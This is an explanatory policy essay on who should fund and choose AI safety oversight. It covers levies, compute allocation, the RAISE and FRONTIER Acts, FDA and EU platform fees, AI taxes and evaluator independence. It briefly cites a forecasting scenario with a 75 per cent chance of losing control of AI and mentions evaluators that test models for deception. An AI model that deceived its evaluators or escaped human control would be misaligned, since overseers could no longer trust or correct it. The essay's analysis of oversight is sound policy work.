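The form of the levy affects this. A flat bill of £20 million doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. In the simplest textbook case the firm therefore has no reason to change its prices, and the shareholders bear the whole bill. A charge on each sale does raise the cost of that sale. In a competitive market, customers then bear the fraction

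$$\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_D},$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ is the percentage by which sellers change the amount they offer when the price changes by 1 per cent, and $\varepsilon_D$ is the same measure for buyers. If the values are 3 and 1, customers bear three quarters of the charge. Six large developers are not a perfectly competitive market, so the formula is only a rough guide, but the general lesson is that whoever can walk away most easily pays least. Scarce AI researchers can find another employer, so they would probably bear little.

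If the six firms pass on the whole £120 million to 60 million customers, each customer pays £2, and the cost is spread about as thinly as it was under the tax that the firms' payments replaced. Developers argue that they should direct the money partly because a firm that pays for oversight will watch for waste. That argument is weaker if the firm recovers the full cost from its customers, because it then has less reason to watch.

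A levy can also move the cost abroad. Most of the frontier developers that AISI tests are American and sell in many countries, so some of a British levy could fall on American shareholders, or on customers in countries with no say in what Britain tests.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Safety research needs computing power as well as money. A developer can divert computing power from serving customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models which of the two it should come from.

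The model has one developer and a regulator that can see and enforce how the developer divides its computing power. Capability research starts with 50 per cent, customers with 45 and safety research with 5, and total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI on the way. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. The regulator tries to minimise the risk without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount or delaying any stage of development by more than a year.

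Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous stage. It also makes customers wait for better models, and for the computing power that capability research will release when it finishes. Gan therefore compares the risk that each source removes with the services that customers lose. At the allocation he examines, moving one unit of computing share from capability research to safety cuts total hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 4.10, and moving it from customers cuts hazard by 3.29. If all the released computing power can later serve customers, the two moves cost 66.1 and 39.3 units of service:

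$$\frac{4.10}{66.1} \approx 0.062 \quad \text{for research}, \qquad \frac{3.29}{39.3} \approx 0.084 \quad \text{for customers}.$$

Customers are then the better source. If none of the computing power released when the research ends can serve them, they lose much less from a delay. The cost of slowing research falls to 37.1, the first ratio rises to 0.111, and research becomes the better source. Customers are the better source only if they would receive more than 63.5 per cent of computing power after the research ends.

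In the baseline scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. If the developer puts the computing power this frees into safety early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in a milder scenario. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. But the conclusion that the computing power should come from customers is fragile. It reverses if capability research starts with more than about 64 per cent of computing power, and in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of computing spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. It also reverses if the regulator is willing to ask customers for a large enough sacrifice.

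Gan's model contains no prices, so it can't show who would end up paying a levy. It also leaves out lobbying, because the developer in it has no aims. A real developer would probably rather limit its customers' use than slow work on its next AI model. Each customer would lose only a little service and few would complain, so the developer might get the limits it prefers even where cutting research would be better by Gan's figures.

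### People abroad and people not yet born

A safety technique that works in London also works in Lagos and might protect people born in 2060. Neither group can vote on the British budget that pays for it.

Blomquist and colleagues argue that countries, like companies, are tempted to rely on each other's safety work. Suppose Britain's £120 million produced benefits worth £1.2 billion, spread evenly over the world's population. Britain has less than 1 per cent of that population, so its share would be about £10 million. A government that counted only the benefits to its own residents would refuse to spend the money, even though the world would gain ten times the cost.

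A small group of countries may do better than this, just as a small group of firms does. A great power might be "privileged" in Olson's sense, meaning that it would pay for AI safety whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting alone may race each other and lose some of the benefit, or set standards that mainly protect their own lead. Olson found in his work on alliances that small groups still tend to provide too little of a shared good, and that the largest members pay a disproportionate part.

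Britain doesn't fit this pattern well, since it has the best-funded government tester but few of the leading developers. One explanation is that Britain itself gets some of the benefits, such as early warning of cyber attacks and a say in international standards. If so, ministers have a reason to favour work with those benefits over research that helps every country equally. AISI's turn towards security in 2025 is consistent with that, although ministers had other reasons for it too.

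Future people can't organise. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who don't yet know they will be victims. Others have to speak for future people, and almost anyone can claim to. A developer can argue that faster progress will cure their diseases, and a safety researcher can argue that they need her project, but the people concerned can't correct either of them.

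### When diffuse interests win

Large groups sometimes get their way against small ones. The United States has had a Clean Air Act for decades, even though clean air is the kind of cause that Olson's theory expects to fail. Melnick, a political scientist, calls it a classic case for the theory, because each citizen gains a little and a few companies bear heavy costs.

Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, argues that such victories are common and that Olson's followers have misread the history. Trumbull says a diffuse group's main difficulty is persuading legislators that its aims are more legitimate than industry's, and that organisation matters less. Such groups do this through "legitimacy coalitions", in which activists, regulators and some firms unite around a public purpose such as protection from harm. Trumbull uses these coalitions to explain why industry had less power than people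 think over European farm policy and US drug policy. A similar coalition on AI could bring together parents' groups, a public tester and a developer that already runs strict tests and wants its rivals to do the same.

This is a serious objection to any claim that the public is bound to lose. But winning a law doesn't mean controlling its details. DeLong cites a 1981 book by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler whose subtitle describes the Clean Air Act as a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers". If they are right, the public got its law, and an organised industry benefited from how it was written. Most decisions about AI safety funding are about details of this kind, such as which risk to test for or whether to publish an appendix.

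The American elections of November 2026 look at first like a victory for a diffuse interest. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built nearby. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

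Voting suits diffuse interests because it takes so little effort. Olson observed that people who would never give money or time to a cause will still vote for it. But the polls are weak evidence about safety spending. The people who live beside a proposed data centre are a smaller group with larger stakes than taxpayers in general, so Olson's theory predicts that they will organise. The 56 per cent figure also combines AI with data centres, so it doesn't separate voters worried about their electricity bills from voters worried about losing control of AI. And CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes the vote as a referendum on President Trump, with the economy as a main cause of the result.

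Lau and colleagues think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but are unsure what form that action will take. Politicians may well pass some law because they fear angering voters. That fear does less to constrain how an agency picks its tests, because voters can rarely trace a bad choice of test to the politician responsible.

### What this implies about who should decide

Olson's theory explains which groups get heard, whether or not they are right. It gives a reason to distrust any process that relies on whoever turns up. If a public body invites comments on its testing priorities, it will hear mostly from developers, evaluation firms and researchers who want grants. Counting those responses would be a poor way to find out what the public wants, and a lack of complaints from taxpayers doesn't mean they agree. Developers should be able to give evidence, but a body with a duty to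 the wider public should make the final choice and explain it.

Elected legislators have the best claim to decide how much to spend and for what broad purpose, since voters can at least see those decisions and punish legislators for them. Between elections, the public depends more on other checks. *Democracy, populism and concentrated interests* argues that separated powers, independent courts and the rule of law can, under certain conditions, give diffuse interests a fair share of influence. Legislators can also give the public a direct voice, such as through a citizens' panel.

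This doesn't mean that taxpayers should choose individual projects, because someone with £1.74 at stake has as little reason to study evaluation methods as to lobby about them. But officials have aims of their own, so we can't assume they will represent her interests. The argument also doesn't show whether a levy is better than a tax. A levy gives developers a stronger reason to fight over how the government spends the money, and the public may end up bearing its cost anyway.

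A developer with £10 million at stake may still be right when it complains that a test measures the wrong thing. Its interest is a reason to check the claim carefully, so the people who decide need enough expertise to judge the complaint without relying on the company.

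## Should AI developers pay through a levy?

A levy makes the companies that build advanced AI pay for its oversight. New York will begin charging large developers in January 2027, and a bill in Congress would charge them a narrower federal fee. A levy is easier to defend when it funds supervision of the firms that pay it than when it funds research that anyone can use. In both cases, the design of the levy affects how firms and regulators behave.

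### Why developers should pay

A factory that pollutes a river usually has to pay towards cleaning it up, and the same reasoning applies to AI. A frontier developer chooses to build a system that could help someone attack a hospital's computers, and it keeps the profit if nobody does. A pensioner who has never used the system gets none of that profit. If the government tests the system with money from general taxation, she is subsidising one of the developer's business costs. (The developer may pass some of a levy on to its customers, but at least they chose to buy the product.)

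Courts could instead make the developer pay after an attack. But a company can't pay more than it has, so if a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its victims bear most of the loss. The developer also has too little reason to guard against the largest disasters, because it can't lose more than $50 billion. A levy collects money before anything goes wrong, and the government can spend it on prevention.

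Ideally, a levy would charge each developer for the harm it can expect to cause others. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage to people who never bought it. The expected damage, and so the charge, would be $5 million a year. A $1 million safeguard that halved the risk would cut the developer's charge by $2.5 million a year. But nobody can measure the chance well enough to set such a charge, so a levy usually just covers a regulator's costs. A developer that halves its risk still pays the same, so the levy doesn't by itself make anybody more careful, though it may share out the cost more fairly.

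The other main argument for a levy is that it provides steady income. CAISI and AISI both depend on the money legislators and finance ministers allocate to them. A regulator that can recover its costs from developers can hire people on long contracts without waiting for the next budget, and it can charge for extra staff when more companies start training frontier models. But this independence from the budget also makes it harder for legislators to restrain a regulator that spends badly.

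### Why taxpayers should pay instead

Much safety research is a public good, which is the usual reason for funding something from general taxation. A levy on six companies would instead make them pay for work that also helps hospitals, schools and competitors too small to owe the levy.

One could reply that a factory pays to clean up the river it pollutes, even though everybody benefits from the clean water. This argument works well for tests of a developer's own model, since nobody would need them if the developer hadn't built the model. It is less convincing for exploratory research, which may take ten years and mostly help companies that don't exist yet.

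Payers also expect influence. A developer that gives £5 million voluntarily can stop giving, so the recipient has a reason to keep it happy. A compulsory levy protects a public body better in this respect, because firms can't withdraw the money. But they will still want something in return, such as quick decisions or a seat on an advisory board, and they can press for it whenever the legislature reviews the levy. It's hard to make companies pay for the whole regulator without letting them comment on what it does.

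A regulator may also come to depend on the growth of the firms it oversees. Suppose three developers together earn $50 billion and the regulator receives 0.2 per cent of that revenue, or $100 million. If it delays a model that would have added $10 billion to their sales, it loses $20 million. A levy that recovers a fixed cost avoids most of this problem, because the firms owe $100 million between them whether their sales rise or fall. Some dependence remains, because a large payer can threaten to leave and the other firms would have to cover its share.

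### New York's charge and the FRONTIER Act fee

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is New York's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

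Section 1428(4) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes the department charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. This ban is a much bigger threat than the act's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement.

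Pro rata means in proportion, but the act gives no formula and doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. The office can make rules, so it will presumably have to choose the basis.

The office will review reports of safety incidents, receive regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and publish a yearly report from 2028. The act doesn't give it the job of testing models, so the levy will mostly pay for staff to review the information developers submit.

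The proposed federal fee is narrower still. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan's bill on safety rules for developers, would have a new under secretary of commerce collect fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection" (section 4(k)(4)). The subsection covers only a register of large developers and the statements they must file each year. The fee wouldn't pay for reviewing incident reports, or for licensing the private organisations that the very largest developers would have to hire to assess them.

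The two laws would also cover different companies. The federal bill counts a developer as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that spends heavily on training before it has much to sell could owe the federal fee but not New York's.

Both charges recover administrative costs, and neither creates a general research fund. If New York's office costs $10 million to run, developers will pay $10 million, and none of it will fund university research on how to control AI agents.

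The federal bill might even reduce what developers pay. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the RAISE Act among the state laws that the bill's pre-emption clause targets. If the clause overrode New York's charge, developers would stop funding an office that reads their safety reports and would instead fund a federal list of their owners and contact details. Trahan's planned rewrite, which would let states keep stricter laws, could preserve New York's charge.

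A cost-recovery levy can fund much more if the law gives the regulator more to do. A proposed ballot initiative in California would have created a commission that could audit developers, certify evaluators and sometimes delay an expansion of an AI system's capabilities. The California Legislative Analyst's Office estimates in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the commission would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Developers would have paid registration fees and a yearly charge of up to 0.5 per cent of their revenue in California, or in some cases a charge based on their research spending there. The state could have lent the commission up to $10 million for start-up costs, but the commission would have had to repay the loan with interest, so developers would eventually have covered those costs too.

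That fund would also have kept the commission's fines, which could reach 20 per cent of a company's Californian revenue for some violations. A regulator funded partly by fines has a financial incentive to find violations, which is no better than an incentive to overlook them. The initiative didn't reach the November 2026 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

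### Dividing $100 million among three firms

Suppose a regulator needs $100 million a year from three invented firms. Alder sells a popular assistant and trains its models fairly cheaply. Birch earns less but spends heavily on training, and Cedar is small. If $T$ is the total and $x_i$ is whatever the law measures for firm $i$, that firm pays

$$F_i = T \times \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

For equal shares, $x_i$ is simply 1 for every firm.

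| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $35 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Training compute, in units of $10^{27}$ calculations | 2.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Bill with equal shares | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| Bill by revenue | $70 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Bill by training compute | $25 million | $60 million | $15 million |

Equal shares are simple, but they favour large firms. Alder would pay about 0.1 per cent of its revenue and Cedar 0.67 per cent. A fourth firm that had just passed $500 million in revenue would owe $25 million, or 5 per cent of its revenue, so it would have good reason to stay below the threshold. Equal shares also reward mergers. If Alder bought Cedar, the two remaining firms would pay $50 million each. The merged company would save $16.7 million, which Birch would have to pay instead.

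Revenue is a better guide to what a firm can afford, and accountants already check it. But a revenue formula favors firms that build powerful models without selling them. Birch could train the most dangerous model of the three, use it only for its own research, and owe little until it sold access. The regulator would also have to decide which revenue to count. If it counted everything, a company with a large advertising business would owe most of its levy on advertising revenue. If it counted only AI revenue, a firm that sold AI and online storage together would have a reason to attribute most of the price to storage.

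A levy on training compute comes closest to charging for risk, since models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. But a firm that trained an equally capable model with half the computing power would pay less for a model that is just as dangerous. The levy would also charge developers for computing power used to make a model safer, and would leave out the computing power needed to serve millions of users once the model is on sale.

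With a fixed total, a firm's growth also lowers its rivals' bills. If Birch adds one unit of training compute, its bill rises by $3.6 million, compared with $7.7 million for Cedar if Cedar adds the same amount. Birch's increase is smaller because it already pays most of the total.

The regulator could instead bill each firm for the staff hours spent overseeing it. This fits the idea of cost recovery best, but it would give developers a reason not to report safety incidents, since those that did would pay for the investigation. For a body like New York's office, which relies on what developers tell it, that could be worse than any unfairness in the other formulas.

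### What drug companies' fees paid for

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on fees from the companies it regulates. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which Congress passed that year, lets the agency charge companies that apply to sell new drugs. Companies wanted faster reviews, so the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to work to deadlines in return. Industry fees now provide nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two thirds of what it spends on regulating human drugs.

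The law expires every five years, so before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the drug industry over how much the fees should raise, what they should pay for and how fast the agency should work. The usual target is ten months for a standard review and six for an urgent one. The FDA also consults patients and consumer groups, then sends the agreement to Congress. Legislators can change it, but if they let the law lapse, the FDA loses the fees that pay much of its review staff. The current version runs until September 2027.

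The negotiation gives companies a say in how the FDA spends its time, though paying the fee doesn't buy approval. For the first ten years, the fees could pay for the reviews companies needed to bring new drugs to market, but not for monitoring the side effects of drugs already on sale. That monitoring, which patients also needed, had to compete for tax money. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2002 and again in 2007.

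*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. It compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The pre-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the FDA's most serious warning. The first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

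FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that correcting them left no statistically significant link. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data but stood by their conclusion, and a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't prove that anyone rushed, because reviewers with serious doubts about a drug may need until the deadline to resolve them. Late approvals would then include more of the risky drugs anyway.

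Any harm would also have come from the deadlines, which Congress could have set without charging fees. But the industry got those deadlines by negotiating over the fees. AI developers have at least as much reason to want speed, because a model can be out of date within months. A legislature that sets up an AI levy should therefore keep test length out of any negotiation with the firms that pay.

The drug law has one feature worth copying. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's tax funding above a set level, so legislators can't simply replace that funding with the companies' money.

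### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on illegal and harmful content online, has a fee closer to New York's. The European Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. Each company's share depends on its number of monthly users in the EU, and the fee can't exceed 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), which is very little for a company of its size.

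Meta and TikTok sued, arguing that the fee fell too heavily on profitable firms and exempted loss-making rivals with many users, as Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports. A company without net income has its fee capped at zero, however much work it creates for the Commission. The same cap would be a serious flaw in an AI levy, because a developer can train some of the most capable models and still lose money.

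The companies won on a different point. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their 2023 fees (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee*, 2025). The Commission had put its method for counting users into decisions addressed to individual companies. The court ruled that the method belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. But it accepted that the Commission could use a common counting method, according to a European Audiovisual Observatory summary.

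The judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. They kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. The Commission appealed, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). The appeal gave it more time, because the 12 months start only once the judgments are final.

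New York could run into similar trouble, although its courts apply different law. Its office has to turn the words "pro rata" into bills, and developers that dislike the result can afford to challenge it in court. The office would reduce that risk if it invited comments on a formula and published it as a general rule before billing anyone. The legislature would reduce the risk further by writing the formula into the act.

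### Earmarked taxes

Earmarking means reserving the income from a tax or levy for one purpose. An earmarked tax can raise far more than a cost-recovery levy because its rate need not be tied to the cost of that purpose. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax major AI companies on either the value of tokens, the small pieces of data their models process, or AI revenue, whichever brings in more. The rates would start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue and rise with unemployment. The money would go towards creating jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, with the proceeds redistributed in some way.

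If all the revenue of the three invented firms came from AI, a 3 per cent tax would raise $1.5 billion, or fifteen times what their regulator needs. The House bill wouldn't spend the money on safety, which isn't surprising, since voters can see a new nursery more easily than an attack that was prevented.

O'Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, lists AI safety research among the possible uses of an AI tax, along with electricity grid upgrades, worker training and mental health protections. O'Neil compares the tax to the US petrol tax that funds highways.

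A fixed share of such a tax could give safety researchers a large income, but the amount would depend on the industry's sales rather than on what the research needed. If AI revenue doubled, the fund would double even if there weren't twice as many good projects. If revenue collapsed, the fund would shrink while people went on using the models already released. AISI might also gain nothing from a new tax that gave it £50 million a year, because the Treasury could cut AISI's normal budget by the same amount.

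Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes almost the reverse of a levy, a 25 per cent tax credit for frontier developers' own research on security and responsible development. A company that spent $100 million on qualifying work would pay $25 million less tax. The public would therefore cover a quarter of the cost, while the company would choose the projects. Firms would probably do more of this research, but taxpayers would also help pay for research that the firms would have done anyway. Taxpayers would have even less say over the research than under a levy.

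### Taking shares instead of cash

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest American AI companies. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would impose a tax that companies pay in new shares. It would apply to businesses with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including data centres and chips. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

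*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A yearly payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The bill would spend the money on direct payments and on improving living standards, including health care, education and housing. It doesn't list safety research as a use, although $100 million for safety would take only about 0.03 per cent of one year's payout.

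The bill would do more for safety through control of the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and place representatives on company boards. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders supply. The commission would have to promote public safety along with worker welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and its representatives could put these goals ahead of profit. With half the votes, they could press a company to test a model for longer or spend more of its own money on safety, an influence that none of the levies gives the public.

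The payout is less certain. Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* examines the academic proposal behind the bill and points out that AI companies don't usually pay dividends. To get cash, the government would have to sell shares, and would lose influence as it sold them. Sanders' bill provides that no payout shall require the fund to sell its shares, so it is unclear where $350 billion a year would come from. The commission could use its votes to demand dividends, but then the companies would have less to spend on everything else, including safety.

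Owning the companies would also make the government much more dependent on their growth. Avi-Yonah recalls that critics of the government's stake in the chip maker Intel asked whether officials would set policy as stewards of the nation or as shareholders. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. If a strict safety rule cut the fund's value by 1 per cent, the yearly payout would fall by $3.5 billion, or about $10 a person. Few people would campaign over $10, but a politician who had promised a rising dividend would have a new reason to oppose the rule.

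Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Sanders would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and the president could veto it even if Democrats controlled both chambers.

Avi-Yonah thinks control of the companies matters more than revenue, and favours a "golden share", a share that gives a government control rights over a company. Such a share needn't pay a dividend. The government could use it to block a dangerous release and could fund its testers through taxes or a levy, so it wouldn't need the companies to make a profit.

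## Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

A developer can pay for an evaluation without compromising it. Letting the developer decide who gets next year's contract is more dangerous, because an evaluator that wants the work then has a reason to please the developer. Today developers usually both pay evaluators and choose them. Outside evaluators mostly get access when a developer invites or hires them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

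### Four arrangements

The present system is usually called "auditee pays". A legislature could replace it with a tax-funded government evaluator. It could also set up a pooled fund that all the large developers pay into, and have a third party assign evaluators and pay them from the fund, or it could leave the hiring to insurers.

| | Auditee pays | Government evaluator | Pooled fund | Insurer pays |
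|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer | The legislature or a minister | The fund's administrator | The insurer |
| Who pays? | The developer | Taxpayers | All covered developers, through compulsory fees | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer and the evaluator, by contract | The agency, within its remit | The law and the fund's rules | The insurer, which cares about the losses it covers |
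| Who can suppress a finding? | The developer, if the contract allows it | Ministers, or a developer that can withhold its next model | The fund's overseers, and developers that can claim a trade secret | The insurer and the developer, by agreement |

A government evaluator doesn't risk losing a developer's contract, but AISI and CAISI still need developers' consent for much of their testing. Tax funding therefore works best when evaluators also have a legal right to access the models.

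Insurers could also choose and pay evaluators, though this is a less familiar arrangement. An insurer would lose a lot of money if an evaluator flattered the developer, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes insurers as natural employers of auditors for this reason. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million of damage and estimates a 1 per cent yearly chance of a full claim. If an evaluator finds that the chance is really 3 per cent, the insurer's expected claims rise from $5 million to $15 million a year.

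But the insurer can't lose more than $500 million, so it has too little reason to guard against the largest disasters, just like a developer that can't pay for all the harm it does. It also gains nothing by publishing what it learns, since rival insurers could use the information. And unless the law prevents it, the developer chooses the insurer and may prefer one that asks for fewer tests.

### What an adverse finding costs the evaluator

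Suppose an evaluator has a $2 million yearly contract with a developer. After a clean report, it has a 90 per cent chance of renewal. After an adverse finding, the chance falls to 50 per cent. If $V$ is the value of the contract, and $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p_{\text{adverse}}$ are the two chances of renewal, the adverse finding costs the evaluator

$$(p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{adverse}}) \times V = (0.9 - 0.5) \times \$2\text{ million} = \$800{,}000$$

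in expected fees next year.

The loss is larger if clients tend to stay. Suppose that once the developer renews, the chance of each later renewal goes back to 90 per cent. A renewal is then worth $20 million in total expected fees, ignoring interest, so a 40-point drop in its chance costs $8 million.

This can happen without anyone threatening the evaluator, even if the fee for this year's work doesn't depend on what the report concludes. An honest evaluator may accept losing the client, and its reputation for strictness may even win it other work if investors or governments rely on its reports. But if most developers prefer lenient evaluators, those evaluators will grow faster.

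Suppose there are four developers and four evaluators. Each year, a public body draws lots to assign one evaluator to each developer, and a central fund pays every evaluator $2 million.

| | Developer chooses | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fee next year after a clean report | $1.8 million | $2 million |
| Expected fee next year after an adverse report | $1 million | $2 million |
| Cost of an adverse finding | $800,000 | Nothing |

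The evaluator no longer loses money by reporting a problem, but it gains nothing by looking hard for one. If a thorough evaluation costs $1.5 million in staff and computing power and a superficial one costs $500,000, the evaluator can keep an extra $1 million by doing the superficial one.

One remedy is to repeat some of the evaluations. Suppose the fund re-checks one in five and every re-check exposes superficial work. The penalty then has to exceed $5 million, or two and a half years of fees, to make cheating unprofitable:

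$$0.2 \times \text{penalty} > \$1\text{ million}.$$

Excluding an evaluator from the fund for several years might be a large enough penalty. If re-checks catch only half of the bad work, the penalty has to be twice as large as it would be if they caught all of it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in India. Gujarat required certain polluting plants to get yearly reports from private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that tested an alternative.

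The researchers picked 233 of 473 plants at random and changed several parts of the audit system for them at once, while the other 240 kept the old system. They randomly assigned auditors to the 233 plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

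Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust). The re-checks found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard.

Better reports also led the plants to pollute less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the normal variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of it.

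Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one. That makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent firms.

It's harder to know which change was responsible, because the same plants got all of them. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the plants, while the re-checks, and later the bonus, gave them a reason to measure properly. The flat fee may have mattered too, since the usual price of an audit was often too low to pay for a careful one. The invented $2 million contract suggests that either of the two sets of changes would have been weaker alone, but the experiment can't confirm that. A legislature that copied the random assignment but not the re-checks couldn't count on the same result.

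### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They used to sell their ratings to investors, then switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Between those years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's bond ratings from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. The gap disappeared after S&P started charging issuers too. S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds that were likely to bring it larger fees or came from weaker borrowers. This is one change at one agency, but a general economic shift is unlikely to explain it, because that should also have affected Moody's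 ratings of the same bonds.

Competition among credit rating agencies didn't solve the problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings from the two older agencies rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The agencies were competing for the business of the companies they rated, and those companies wanted high ratings.

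Letting banks choose their own rating agencies contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that failed to get a top AAA rating from one agency for a package of mortgages would go to another agency. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

One advantage of the issuer-pays system is that a company may share private information with a rater it hired that it would keep from a stranger. An AI developer might likewise be more open with an evaluator it trusts. This matters less if the law gives evaluators a right to the information.

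### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators are much scarcer than people who can measure smoke. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise. Apollo mostly tests for deception, while SecureBio looks at biological risks. If only one organisation can do a certain test well, random assignment isn't possible for that test.

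Random assignment also leaves personal ties in place. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and developers' staff often know each other and have similar ideas about which risks matter. A researcher who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient even if she was assigned to evaluate it by lottery. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between evaluator and developer jobs, but with so few experts, a long waiting period might leave nobody to do the evaluations.

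Re-checks would be harder for AI evaluations because there is no agreed limit for how much help a model may give someone planning a cyber attack. A technician in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators could run the same tests on a model and disagree about the risk. Re-checks would be easier in another way, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas the smoke from a chimney is gone by the next day. The law would have to require developers to keep that copy, because evaluators complain that developers sometimes change a model in the middle of an evaluation.

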